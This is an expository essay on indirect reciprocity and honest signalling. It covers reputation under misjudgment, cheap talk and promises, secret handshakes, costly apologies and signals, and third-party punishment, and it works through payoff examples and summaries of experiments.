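Giving people the benefit of the doubt can make misjudgments more common. In 2021, Schmid and colleagues had followers of L1 forgive 5% of the acts they would otherwise have condemned. With misreadings alone, these players thought badly of one another 11.6% of the time and well of defectors 7.5% of the time. Forgiveness raised the first figure to 12.5% and the second to 13.9%. An observer who forgives a defector goes on to help him, and she also condemns people who still refuse him. Both figures fell slightly below their original levels, to 10.9% and 7.4%, when players instead kept their low opinion of someone but occasionally helped him anyway.

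Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, had more success with graded reputations. Each observer adds 1 to a donor's score when she approves of an act and subtracts 1 when she disapproves. She treats anyone with a score of zero or more as good. If Ben has a score of 3 with Ann and she misreads one of his acts, he drops to 2, which still counts as good, so she still helps him. With such scores, four of the leading eight kept cooperation well above 75% even when observers misread 10% of acts. However, everyone in the model uses the same scale and threshold.

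People may already judge in roughly this way. Xia and colleagues cite experiments by Cuesta and others in which participants considered all the past acts they could see and gave more weight to the latest. But a longer memory helps more under some norms than others. Xia and colleagues simulated players on a grid who judged their neighbours by several past acts. Of the four norms they compared, stern judging led to the least cooperation. One likely reason is that neighbouring defectors can build up good records by refusing to cooperate with one another.

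Another approach is to get people to share their opinions. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) models gossip as randomly chosen people adopting, one at a time, someone else's opinion. Disagreement is greatest without gossip and disappears if gossip goes on long enough. A central authority that assigned every reputation would eliminate disagreement immediately. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that norms which fail when people judge privately may sustain full cooperation when people share and discuss what they know.

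People who pool their opinions can agree about someone and still be wrong, since they see only acts and have to infer intentions. *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases* distinguishes cases where a donor means to help but fails from cases where an observer misreads what a donor did. If each happens 5% of the time and nine in ten donors who meet a good recipient mean to help, then 47% of the refusals that observers think they see in these encounters come from donors who meant to help.

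### Whether people judge in context

The 2001 study by Milinski and colleagues pointed to image scoring, but later experiments have had more mixed results. Hilbe and colleagues cite laboratory and field studies from 2000 to 2016 as evidence that people differ considerably in the norms they use. Some people never help, and some always do. Swakman, Molleman, Ule and Egas reported in 2016 that others follow more sophisticated strategies that use higher-order information.

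*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, published in 2025, describes human behaviour as largely consistent with the principles behind the leading eight, but reports mixed evidence on whether people accept justified defection. That exception matters because people who used image scoring would also follow all the other shared principles.

A 2026 experiment, *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, found that second-order information influenced the reputations of people who had cooperated, more so within a group than across the group's boundary. Participants therefore sometimes cared whom a person had helped. But this finding is about helpers, so it does not settle whether people excuse someone for refusing to help a defector.

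People may also have good reason to ignore context. *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* points out that in most laboratory experiments participants judge one another privately, so a player who refuses to help a defector cannot be sure the others know the defector's record. If his good reputation is worth 3 and he saves 1 by refusing, he should refuse only if there is at least a two-in-three chance that they will accept his reason. Otherwise he does better to help, even if he and everyone else believe in justified defection. So people could behave as if they used image scoring because they doubt that others have the same information. The experiments described here do not test that explanation directly.

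Gossip could supply the missing information, and people do act on it. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites a 2007 experiment in which participants based their decisions on other people's reports, even unreliable ones. Hilbe and colleagues add that gossip can change people's beliefs and align their behaviour even when they have all witnessed the same act. But the benefits may be only partly due to gossip itself. In a 2019 study by Fehr and Sutter, players were more trusting and trustworthy when an observer could send a message about one of them, but a substantial share of the improvement came simply from the observer being present.

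## The view that free statements of intent can be informative

Ann can't rely on a record if Ben arrived in town yesterday, but she can ask him what he will do. He may say that he will help the next person who asks, though a defector could say this just as easily. Farrell and Rabin (1996) reply in *Cheap Talk* that although speaking doesn't directly affect the speaker's payoff, people act on what they hear. If the speaker would suffer from the listener's mistake, he has a reason to tell the truth, even if he would lie whenever it suited him.

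### When speaker and listener want similar things

In Farrell and Rabin's first example, a company can give Sally either a demanding job or an undemanding one. Sally knows whether she has high ability, but the company thinks the odds are even. If an able Sally would be bored in the undemanding job and a less able Sally would be overwhelmed in the demanding one, she has no reason to lie, and the company can simply ask her. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, so the company learns nothing from the claim.

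In most real cases, the speaker's and listener's interests partly align. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that a speaker who has some reason to mislead can still be informative if she is vague. In equilibrium, she divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval contains the truth.

For example, suppose Sally's ability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and she wants the company's estimate to be as close as possible to 10 points above the truth. Exact figures won't work, because she would add 10, and if the company subtracted 10 she would add 20. But suppose she says only "low" or "high", and the company takes these to mean below or above 30. It then estimates her ability at 15 or 65. If her true ability is 20, she would like an estimate of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so she truthfully says "low".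 If it is 40, she would like 50, which is closer to 65, so she truthfully says "high".

Sally could credibly use three intervals if she wanted to exaggerate by only 5 points, but the company could learn nothing from her if she wanted to exaggerate by 25 or more. Kono and Kandori (2021) found some incorrect statements in Crawford and Sobel's proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem.

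Shared interests make informative talk possible but do not guarantee it. If the company ignores everything Sally says, she has no reason to choose her words carefully, so the company is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin call this a babbling equilibrium and note that every game of this kind has one. They find this outcome absurd when people share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. In practice, listeners start from the ordinary meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

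### Two tests for a promise

Sally's ability is already fixed when she speaks, but Ben is talking about something he has yet to do. Farrell and Rabin therefore apply two tests to statements of intent. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker would have an incentive to do what he said once the listener believed him. If two friends want to eat together and one says which restaurant she is going to, her message passes both tests.

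The economist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a message can pass the second test and fail the first. His example is a stag hunt in which two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each get 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0 and the other gets 8. Suppose Artemis says she will hunt stag. If Calliope believes her and does the same, Artemis gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it, so the message is self-committing. But even if Artemis means to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. Aumann concluded that Calliope should learn nothing from the message. She should hunt stag only if she is at least 87.5% sure Artemis will.

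Farrell and Rabin take Aumann's objection seriously but suspect that talk would do a good deal to help the two hunters coordinate. The objection assumes, rather oddly, that Artemis expects Calliope to believe her but still plans to hunt rabbits, even though she would then do better to hunt stag. It is more persuasive if Artemis doubts that her words will have any effect.

In a one-shot donation game, a promise fails both tests. Suppose John promises to give blood to Bill. Even if Bill believes him and gives, John does better by refusing, so he has no reason to keep his word. He also gains 3 from Bill's gift whatever he plans to do, so he would make the promise either way. Bill does better by refusing too, even if he trusts John completely. Purely selfish players therefore learn nothing from each other's promises. Ben is in the same position with Ann, since he wants her help whether or not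 he means to help the next person.

### Why someone might keep his word

Defenders of cheap talk can answer that few real people are like John. Farrell and Rabin write that people lie less, and question each other's statements less, than game theory suggests. They cite an experiment in which bargainers who could talk achieved more of the possible gains from trade than theory allows for selfish players. Farrell and Rabin take this as a sign that some people tell the truth despite incentives to lie.

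The simplest way to model such people is to give them a cost of lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier theory into models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie, and models in the tradition of Crawford and Sobel, in which lying is free. Models with a lying cost cover the cases in between, where people can lie but lying is costly. Unlike the cost of a costly signal, a lying cost doesn't fall on honest speakers.

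Ben keeps a promise when his lying cost exceeds what he would gain by defecting, which is 1 in the donation game. If lying costs in the population are spread evenly between 0 and 1.67, 40% of people will keep a promise to help. If they would gain only 0.5 by breaking the promise, 70% will keep it, and if they would gain 1.5, only 10% will. Someone who reliably keeps promises when there is little to gain by breaking them may therefore break one when there is more to gain.

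*Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) models people who report private information both through free talk and through a second kind of message that lowers their payoff if they falsify it. As that loss shrinks, the model comes arbitrarily close to one with free talk alone, so a very small loss from lying makes little difference.

Guilt works a little differently because it can depend on what the other person expected. Suppose Ben's guilt at refusing Dora equals half the benefit she expected from him. If she thinks he is 40% likely to help, she expects 1.2, and refusing gives him guilt worth 0.6. Refusing also saves him 1, so he refuses. If he promises to help and she becomes 80% sure that he will, she expects 2.4. His guilt at refusing would then be worth 1.2, which is more than he would save, so he helps. His promise is self-committing only because Dora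 believed it. A known liar would feel less guilt, since people expect less of him.

People may also enjoy cooperating with those who cooperate. Farrell and Rabin read the experimental evidence as showing that people who play the prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes treat it as a coordination game. If John gets extra satisfaction worth more than 1 when both men give, he will prefer to give whenever he expects Bill to give. The dilemma then becomes a kind of stag hunt in which promises are self-committing, although Aumann's objection still applies.

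Even someone with no conscience may keep a promise if others will punish him for breaking it. If Ben would lose one benefit worth 3 when caught, the threat is enough only if people discover broken promises more than a third of the time, the same threshold as for reputation in general. The promise itself makes a difference only if people treat a broken promise more harshly than an ordinary refusal.

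The punishment also has to be much larger for Ben's promise to be self-signalling. If Ann's help is worth 3 to him, he gains from her believing his promise even when he plans to refuse the next person, unless he expects to lose more than 3 later. Farrell and Rabin make the same point about two firms that agree to restrict their output. Each firm wants the other to cut back, whether or not it plans to cut back itself. An invitation to collude would therefore be self-signalling only if the punishment left a cheat sufficiently worse off than if the firms had never tried to cooperate. Farrell and Rabin think this may sometimes happen.

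### How much a promise should change Ann's estimate

Suppose that 40% of people keep their word. Before Ben says anything, Ann should think it 40% likely that he is one of them. If everyone makes promises, then 40 of every 100 people who promise keep their word, so hearing Ben's promise leaves her estimate at 40%.

Now suppose that all 40 of the reliable people promise but only half of the other 60 do. Of the 70 people who promise, 40 will keep their word, and Ann's estimate rises to 40/70, or 57%. If only six of the unreliable people promised, it would rise to 87%. In general, if a share h of people are reliable and a share r of the others promise, the estimate after a promise is

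h/(h + (1 − h)r).

A promise is therefore more informative when more unreliable people stay silent, but they have less reason to stay silent as promises become more valuable. Suppose the 40 reliable people would help whether or not they had promised. By the rule above, the other 60 must have lying costs below 1, or they would keep their promises too. Suppose those costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If promising raises a person's chance of receiving help by one sixth, it is worth 0.5, and the 30 people whose lying costs are below 0.5 will promise falsely. Ann's estimate after a promise is then 57%. If promising raises the chance by one third, it is worth 1, so all 60 will promise falsely and her estimate returns to 40%. In this example, people can learn from promises only if promising raises the chance of receiving help by less than one third.

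Promises can still be useful when they are uninformative. Suppose instead that the 40 would help only if they had promised to. Keeping the promise loses each of them 1, so they will promise only if they gain at least 1 by doing so. A gain that large is enough to make all the unreliable people promise too. Ann therefore cannot tell the two groups apart, but 40 people in 100 now help, whereas none would have helped without promises.

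### The secret handshake

These calculations hold the share of reliable people fixed, but in an evolving population it changes because people imitate successful strategies. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, Robson (1990) considered games with several evolutionarily stable strategies, which are strategies that rare alternatives cannot invade once everyone uses them. He asked what happens when a population has settled on one with a low payoff and a mutant appears that can send a free signal, which he called a secret handshake.

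In the stag hunt, for example, everyone in the population might hunt rabbits and get 7. The mutants hunt stag with anyone who gives the handshake and rabbits with everyone else. They get 9 from one another and 7 from the rest, so they spread. A cheat who gives the handshake and then hunts rabbits gets only 8 from a stag hunter. Once everyone gives the handshake, the stag hunters do better than the cheats as long as cheats are less than one eighth of the population. The free signal can therefore last, even though Aumann's objection applies to it.

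Cooperation based on a free signal does not last in the same way in the prisoner's dilemma. Wiseman and Yilankaya's *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* studies mutants who cooperate with anyone who gives the handshake and defect against everyone else. With the payoffs of the donation game and a free signal, two of these mutants get 2 each when they meet, while two ordinary defectors get 0, so the mutants can invade a population of defectors. But a second wave of mutants can then invade by giving the handshake and defecting. An imitator gets 3 from an honest handshaker and gives nothing, so against anyone who gives the handshake he does better than an honest mutant by 1. Once two thirds of those who give the handshake are imitators, the honest ones average 3 × 1/3 − 1 = 0 when they meet others who give it, the same as ordinary defectors.

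A population can escape this state again if a mutant appears with a new handshake. Wiseman and Yilankaya found that cooperation occurs a positive fraction of the time even as mutations become extremely rare, and in their simulations it could last for long periods. Sending their signal could also reduce the sender's payoff, which makes it harder for the first handshakers to spread.

Having many possible signals should help cooperators, since they can switch to a new one once defectors have learned the old one. Santos, Pacheco and Skyrms (2011), in *Co-evolution of pre-play signaling and cooperation*, found that having more signals helps cooperation, even when none has a fixed meaning at the start. The effect of signalling also depends on the type of problem. Pacheco, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2015), in *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action with Signaling for a Quorum*, modelled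 groups that succeed only if enough members take part. They allowed for cheats and found that signalling promoted cooperation when coordinated action was most needed.

*The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026) reports simulations of this turnover with 1,800 agents and 100 signals. Each agent inherited a tendency to send certain signals and a list of the signals to which it would respond by cooperating. A signal that attracted cooperation spread, then attracted exploitation and lost its effect, and another took its place. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation survived but defection was more common, and usually one agent in a meeting cooperated and the other defected. In the stag hunt, nearly every agent cooperated.

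The signals in these simulations were not free, but sending one reduced an agent's payoff by at most 0.5, compared with a payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation. A signal's popularity depended less on this reduction than on how much cooperation the signal currently attracted, so free signals would plausibly go through the same cycle. Abolhasani and colleagues also found that they could not explain how cooperation survived in the prisoner's dilemma from the population's average behaviour alone. They had to include correlations that arise when signals are rare and agents inherit both their signals and their responses. This is probably because the few agents who send a new signal are mostly close relatives, who tend to respond to it in the same way. If so, Ann can learn something from a greeting that only a few cooperators use, but less once it becomes well known.

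### Why people dislike hypocrites

Imitators would do worse if people punished false talk, and some evidence suggests that people are inclined to do so. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) proposed that people dislike hypocrites because hypocrites, by condemning others, falsely signal that they behave well themselves. They tested this in five online studies.

*We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes the first study, in which 619 participants read about misdeeds such as cheating in an exam or taking performance-enhancing drugs. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the misdeed, but only if they did not know how that character behaved. In the second study, condemning a misdeed improved a character's reputation more than saying outright that he or she did not do such things.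 This is a little surprising, since condemnation makes no explicit claim about the speaker's own conduct.

In the third study, participants judged hypocrites, who did what they had condemned, more harshly than liars, who did what they had denied doing, although the difference was small and may not be reliable. The fourth study best separates the false-signal explanation from a simple dislike of inconsistency. Some characters condemned an act but admitted that they sometimes did it themselves. Participants judged these "honest hypocrites" no more harshly than people who did the same thing and had said nothing. In the fifth study, hypocrites who admitted to a different but equally serious misdeed did not benefit in this way.

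These findings suggest where a social penalty for false promises might come from, but they don't show that it is large enough to keep people honest. Participants rated fictional characters whose misdeeds they knew about, and did not have to decide whether to help anyone. The characters also condemned other people's behaviour rather than making promises. And a penalty deters liars only if others discover their lies often enough.

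The penalty may also discourage careful statements. Huppert and colleagues, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, report that people who admit to a nuanced moral position fare even worse than hypocrites. If the same is true of promises, Ben may do better to promise Ann that he will always help than to tell her truthfully that he usually does.

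## The view that only costly signals should be believed

Ann learns little from Ben's promise if every defector would make the same one. She could ignore what he says until he gives up something that a defector would not. Such a signal is honest only if it costs more than Ann's trust is worth to a defector and less than it is worth to a cooperator. A high cost alone does not ensure this. If cooperators and defectors would both gain 3 from her trust, both would send a signal that costs 2 and neither would send one that costs 4.

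A costly apology can be a credible signal of intent. Suppose Ben and Dora used to help each other every round, until he let her down and she left. If she takes him back and he means to cooperate, he will gain 2 per round, or 8 if they can expect four more rounds. If he means to defect again, he will gain 3 in the first round and she will leave for good. An apology that costs him between 3 and 8 is therefore worth making only if he is sincere, whereas he would make a costless apology either way. In *Cooperating to show that you care*, Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues (2021) give much the same reason for thinking that costly apologies are more credible than cheap talk, and cite work by Ohtsubo and Watanabe from 2009. But if Ben and Dora could expect only one and a half more rounds, no cost would make the apology worthwhile only when he was sincere, because he would gain 3 whether he cooperated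 or defected.

### Signals of ability and signals of intent

Barclay and colleagues point out that honest senders can differ from dishonest ones in how much they lose by signaling or in how much they gain. A good fighter is less likely to get hurt in a fight, so picking fights can be an honest signal of strength. A hungry chick gains more from food than a full one, so begging can be an honest signal of hunger.

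Most signalling models concern ability. A philanthropist's gift, for example, shows that he is rich, but not whether he would keep his word. Signals of intent usually cost everyone about the same, but some people gain more from sending them. A suitor who plans to stay gains more from an expensive courtship than one who plans to leave.

In Barclay and colleagues' model, people differ in how much they value each other's welfare. Suppose a mother is deciding whether to leave her child with a neighbour. If she doesn't, both women get 0. If she does and the neighbour watches the child, both get 1. If the neighbour goes to sleep instead, the neighbour gets 1.5 and the mother loses 1. Let V be the weight the neighbour gives the mother's welfare relative to her own. Watching the child is worth 1 + V to the neighbour and sleeping is worth 1.5 − V, so she will watch if V is above 0.25.

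Now suppose the neighbour can first give the mother some food, which is worth 1 to the mother and wins her trust. A neighbour who will sleep gains V from the mother's enjoyment of the food and 1.5 − V afterwards, a total of 1.5. A neighbour who will watch the child gains V from the food and 1 + V afterwards, a total of 1 + 2V. If the food costs 1.6, giving it is worthwhile only for neighbours whose V is above 0.3, and all of those neighbours will watch the child. The food also costs more than it is worth to the mother, so nobody would give it without hoping to be trusted. Unlike Ben and Dora, the two women need never deal with each other again.

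How costly a signal must be to be believed depends on how tempting it is to cheat. In a stag hunt, cheating a cooperative partner brings a smaller payoff than cooperating. Barclay and colleagues found that very low-cost signals can be honest in this game unless the sender wants to harm the receiver, which agrees with the case for cheap talk. Demanding costly signals is therefore more reasonable in situations like the prisoner's dilemma than as a general rule.

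### How a partner can repay the cost

Someone who gives up 4 to look trustworthy has to recover it, for example by winning a good partner. If she gains 2 each time they work together, she has gained more than she gave up after the third time.

This differs from the indirect reciprocity of the donation game because the people who respond to the signal also benefit. If Ann helps Ben because he was generous to Carl, she gives up 1. If she chooses him as a partner for the same reason, she expects to do better than she would with someone else, so she needs no further reason to pay attention to his generosity.

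Barclay and colleagues describe something like this among the Martu, Aboriginal people of Australia's Western Desert. Martu women hunt small animals and share the cooked meat so that everyone present gets about the same amount. Better hunters therefore give away a larger proportion of their catch, and they get no extra meat in return. But women who share more generously tend to have generous hunting partners, and the women say it is hard to find a partner who will split the catch evenly. They also value the trust that sharing creates, which lets them leave their children with friends while they hunt. These observations fit the theory, although generous women might pair up for other reasons, such as friendship or kinship.

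### Throwing away what one has saved

Partner choice is no use to Ben when he has to decide whether to help Carl, whom he knows to be a defector. Refusing will damage Ben's reputation unless observers also know about Carl and take that into account. In *The price of being seen to be just*, Tanaka, Ohtsuki and Ohtsubo (2016) proposed another way for Ben to protect his reputation. Refusing saves him the 1 that helping would have cost, and he can then throw that money away where others can see. Observers don't need to know anything about Carl, because they consider Ben good if he either helped or threw the money away, and bad if he did neither.

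To find out when this strategy is stable, suppose that players meet at random in each round, that each is equally likely to be donor or recipient, and that another round follows with probability ω. If everyone uses the strategy and nobody makes mistakes, all players stay in good standing. Each gives up c half of the time and receives b half of the time. Since the game lasts 1/(1 − ω) rounds on average, each earns

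(b − c)/(2(1 − ω)).

A defector who neither helps nor signals starts in good standing and receives help until his first turn as donor. The chance that he is the recipient in the first round is 1/2. The chance that a second round takes place and that he is the recipient in both is ω/4, and so on. These chances add up to 1/(2 − ω), so he earns b/(2 − ω). The signallers earn more when

ω > 2c/(b + c).

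With c = 1 and b = 3, the chance of another round must exceed one half, so the game must last more than two rounds on average. When ω is 0.8, a signaller earns 5 and a defector earns 2.5.

The same condition keeps out players who help everybody but never signal. Both kinds of player do equally well until one accidentally fails to help. A signaller then throws away the 1 he meant to give and stays in good standing. An unconditional helper keeps the 1, but nobody helps him until his next turn as donor, which loses him bω/(2 − ω) on average. When ω is 0.8 he saves 1 and loses 2, and when ω is 0.5 he saves 1 and loses 1. The advantage of signalling is therefore small if accidents are rare.

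A player who signals has to give up as much as one who helps, which is 1. If throwing away 0.2 were enough, a player could refuse everyone, throw away 0.2 each time and keep the same reputation as someone who helped. Such players would spread until nobody helped. If signalling meant throwing away more than 1, Ben would do better to help Carl than to refuse him and signal.

At the right price, the signal removes the penalty for punishing a defector, but it gives Ben no positive reason to punish, because helping Carl and refusing him both leave Ben 1 poorer and in good standing. Tanaka and colleagues tested their strategy only against players who never signal. A player who helped everybody, and threw money away only after accidents, would do just as well as the signallers. Such players could become common by chance, and defectors could then exploit them.

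### Two experiments with students

Tanaka and colleagues then tested whether people would use and understand the signal, in two experiments with 107 and 102 students at a Japanese university. On each turn as donor, a student received 5 yen and could either keep it or give it up so that the recipient got 10 yen. The students thought they were playing with one another, but a computer program played all the other parts. The program also blocked 10% of gifts to imitate accidents.

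In the signalling condition, students could see whether a recipient had last given, discarded or kept the money, and those who did not give could discard the 5 yen. In the standing condition, students could not discard the money, but they had second-order information about whom the recipient had refused.

Students in the first experiment could not copy the other players, because they never saw whether anyone had given to them and the program chose their reported earnings at random. Even so, 48 of the 52 students in the signalling condition discarded money at least once. They did so most often after accidents, less often after refusing a bad recipient, and least often after refusing a good one.

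Tanaka and colleagues classed students as unjustified defectors if they refused good recipients more than 80% of the time, and classed the rest as justified defectors if they refused bad recipients more than 80% of the time. The 19 justified defectors discarded the money after 34.1% of their refusals, and the 13 unjustified defectors after 0.7%. An observer could therefore be fairly confident that someone who discarded the money was not an unjustified defector. Keeping the money was much weaker evidence that someone was an unjustified defector, because justified defectors also kept it after about two thirds of their refusals.

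In the second experiment, students saw what each donor did, and four of the five simulated players followed the strategy for that condition. Students used the signal more often. This time nobody refused good recipients more than 80% of the time, so Tanaka and colleagues lowered the cutoff for unjustified defectors to 50% and found five. These five discarded the money 48% of the time, compared with 82% for 18 justified defectors. Justified defectors had signalled nearly 50 times as often as unjustified ones in the first experiment, but only 1.7 times as often in the second. Unjustified defectors may have begun to imitate the signal once they could see that it worked, but five people, chosen by a looser standard, are too few to tell.

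In both experiments, students gave more often to recipients who had discarded their money than to those who had refused to give and kept it. In the first experiment, students gave most often to recipients who had given.

The standing condition produced weaker evidence that people judge acts in context. In the first experiment, students gave less to anyone who had refused, whether or not the refusal was justified. In the second, they gave more often to justified than to unjustified defectors, perhaps because they had learned the rule from the simulated players. They also took slightly longer to decide than students in the signalling condition (2.5 seconds versus 2.2). People therefore seem to understand a visible sacrifice more easily than a history of who refused whom. But Tanaka and colleagues note that they have yet to verify whether a group of real people would arrive at this system by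 themselves.

### Punishing as a signal

Ben might also give up something to punish Carl for refusing to help someone else (third-party punishment). *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) argues that trustworthy people tend to lose less on balance by doing this. The incentives that make it worthwhile for them to be trustworthy, such as rewards from people they treat well, may also reward them for protecting others. They attract more partners too, and these partners can help them if the person they punish retaliates.

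Suppose half of a group of 100 people are trustworthy. Ann gains 1 if she chooses a trustworthy partner and loses 2 if she chooses an untrustworthy one. Punishing is easy enough to be worthwhile for 40% of the trustworthy people and 10% of the others, so 20 trustworthy and 5 untrustworthy people punish. If Ann chooses one of these 25 at random, she gains 0.4 on average. If she chooses one of the 75 who don't punish, she loses 0.8 on average.

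Now suppose that people can also help, and that 80% of the trustworthy and 10% of the others find helping cheap, whether or not they find punishing cheap. Of the people who find punishing cheap but helping expensive, four are trustworthy and between four and five are not. Ann would lose about 0.6 on average by choosing one of them. A person who punishes but doesn't help is now a bad choice, because not helping is stronger evidence of being untrustworthy than punishing is of being trustworthy. Jordan and colleagues therefore predicted that punishment would be a weaker signal when people could also help.

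They tested this with an online game in two stages. In the first, a participant had a chance to pay to punish someone who had refused to share money with a third person, a chance to share money himself, or both chances, with different people. In the second, another participant, the chooser, decided how much money to send him. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the first participant decided how much to return. The amount sent measured the chooser's trust, and the share returned measured how trustworthy the first participant was.

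| Signal | Increase in share sent | Increase in share returned |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing, when helping was impossible | 16 points | 8 points |
| Punishing, when helping was possible | 4 points | −0.3 points |
| Helping, when punishing was impossible | 39 points | 25 points |
| Helping, when punishing was possible | 37 points | 22 points |

The increases are in percentage points, compared with people who did not send the signal. When punishment was the only signal available, choosers trusted punishers more, and punishers returned a larger share of the money. The experimenters tripled the money, so the extra 8 points came to about 24 cents for each dollar entrusted. When people could also help, 30% punished instead of 41%. Choosers still trusted punishers a little more, but punishers returned no more than people who did not punish.

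Fear is unlikely to explain why Choosers sent punishers more money in the trust game. Jordan and colleagues tested this in another experiment with a second stage in which the recipient could reject a low offer, so Choosers had a reason to appease a vengeful recipient. They sent punishers only 3 points more in that game, compared with 16 points more in the trust game.

Other studies also found that helping is the better signal. In *Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation* (2021), Dhaliwal, Patil and Cushman report 24 studies with 21,296 participants. Participants saw third parties who compensated a victim as better partners than those who punished the offender, and even punitive observers preferred the compensators. In *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, people spent more on both helping and punishing when watched, but the increase was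 larger for helping.

Punishment may become even more ambiguous when the punisher profits from it. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* reports experiments in which people cooperated less when punishers could make money from punishing. Cooperation didn't decline when punishers could act only against unfair offers, which suggests that people were partly worried about undeserved punishment.

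### Helping without checking the price

A helper may also reveal something by how he decides. Suppose that helping costs between 0 and 10 pence, with every amount equally likely, and that Ben can look up the exact cost before deciding. If he is committed, and helping is worth 10 pence to him for whatever reason, he will help in any case and loses nothing by not looking. If he is half-hearted, and helping is worth only 4 pence to him, looking lets him help only when the cost is below 4 pence, which gains him an average of 0.8 pence per opportunity. Helping without looking would lose him 1 pence on average, leaving him 1.8 pence worse off than if he had looked.

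Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested this idea in two experiments. In one, participants chose whether to find out exactly what cooperating would cost them. In the other, the experimenters timed how long participants considered the cost. Participants were less likely to check, and decided faster, when others could see how they decided. Observers trusted uncalculating cooperators more, and these cooperators were in fact more trustworthy.

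The second of these findings has held up better than the first. Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, repeated the cost-checking experiment with British participants. Helpers who had not checked the cost were again more trustworthy, but the evidence that observers trusted them more was mixed. Not checking was not a sign of trustworthiness among punishers, but it was among people who decided not to punish. Engeler and Raihani had predicted this result for non-punishers because someone who decides not to punish without checking the cost may simply dislike harming people, while someone who checks first may be put off by the cost.

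Observers also care whether a generous person knew that generosity might pay. In *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014) had participants divide money generously or meanly with someone else. Only some of them knew that their choice might affect whether another participant trusted them later. Generosity was more persuasive when it came from people who had not known this, and when the other participant could be sure it was real. A generous division cost the same whether or not people had known, so a signal's cost cannot be all that matters. Participants who had been mean lied about it when they could, and then proved untrustworthy.

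### Waste and wealth

One objection to costly signals is that they waste resources. In the second experiment by Tanaka and colleagues, students in the signalling condition earned 388 yen on average, while those in the standing condition earned 440. Tanaka and colleagues reply that keeping track of second-order information takes mental effort, which these earnings don't reflect.

The theory does not guarantee that a signal will be useful to anyone. In the model of Barclay and colleagues, a gift can be an honest signal even if it is worth nothing to the recipient. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* similarly concludes that what a contribution to a joint project reveals depends on its cost to the contributor, not on how much good it does, so a useless display of loyalty can work just as well. A group could therefore keep demanding such displays long after it could have found something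 better.

But waste isn't necessary either. Instead of throwing away the 1 he saved by refusing Carl, Ben could give it to Dora, who would gain 3. Tanaka and colleagues allow for this when they say that any act could serve as the signal if genuine defectors have no incentive to perform it. The experiments on punishment also suggest that people find help more convincing than costly acts that help nobody directly. The objection is therefore a good reason to choose signals that benefit someone, but a weak reason to ignore costly signals altogether.

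Differences in wealth are harder to deal with. In the example of the apology, any price between 3 and 8 separated sincere people from insincere ones. Suppose the price is 4, but a rich man feels it as only 1 and a poor man feels it as 10. If both value Dora's company equally, the rich man will pay even if he means to defect, and the poor man won't pay even if he is sincere, so Dora would learn who was rich rather than who was sincere. This problem is smaller when both the price and the gain are in money, because a rich man then cares less about the gain too. But a poor man may still be unable to pay in advance.

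Observers can correct for this if they know what people can afford. Barclay and colleagues report that Martu hunters gain a reputation for generosity by giving away a larger proportion of their catch, not just a larger amount. Members of a small camp can see how much each hunter brought back, but Ann doesn't know what a stranger earns. Dominance may also make a signal less costly, as wealth does. *Both Loved and Feared* suggests that dominant people can punish at less cost to themselves, and that the gain in reputation may be open only to them.

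### Whether honest people have to pay

The most basic objection is that a signal can be honest without being costly to honest people. The honesty condition requires only that defectors not benefit from sending the signal. Making the signal costly to send can ensure this, but so can penalizing cheating. Helping without looking also meets the condition, at no cost to a committed helper.

Suppose Ben apologises to Dora in words alone, but will lose 10 if she proves he has cheated her again. He would gain 3 by cheating, so the penalty deters him if she can prove it more than 30% of the time. If he is sincere, he loses nothing. Without the penalty, he would have had to spend more than 3 to convince her. A deposit that he forfeits if he cheats would work the same way.

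The model by Tanaka and colleagues partly supports this argument. When accidents are rare, the condition for keeping out plain defectors does not depend on the signal's cost, because they never send the signal and are deterred by the loss of future help. The cost still has to be high enough to deter players who would fake the signal. If it is too high, though, unconditional helpers do better than signallers, who incur it after every accident.

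A cost paid in advance does have an advantage over a later penalty. If Ben has already spent 4 on his apology and then cheats Dora, she only has to notice and leave. To make him pay a penalty, she has to prove that he cheated to someone who can enforce it. Penalties can also fall on honest people by mistake. If 5% of sincere apologisers wrongly lost 10, their average loss would be 0.5. That is still much less than 3, but the average would rise to 3 if 30% were wrongly penalised.

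## Whether people do what they say

The most sceptical view is that Ann should ignore a promise that Ben gives up nothing to make. Defenders of cheap talk expect many people to keep their word anyway. Experimenters can test these views by letting strangers talk and then giving them a reason to cheat.

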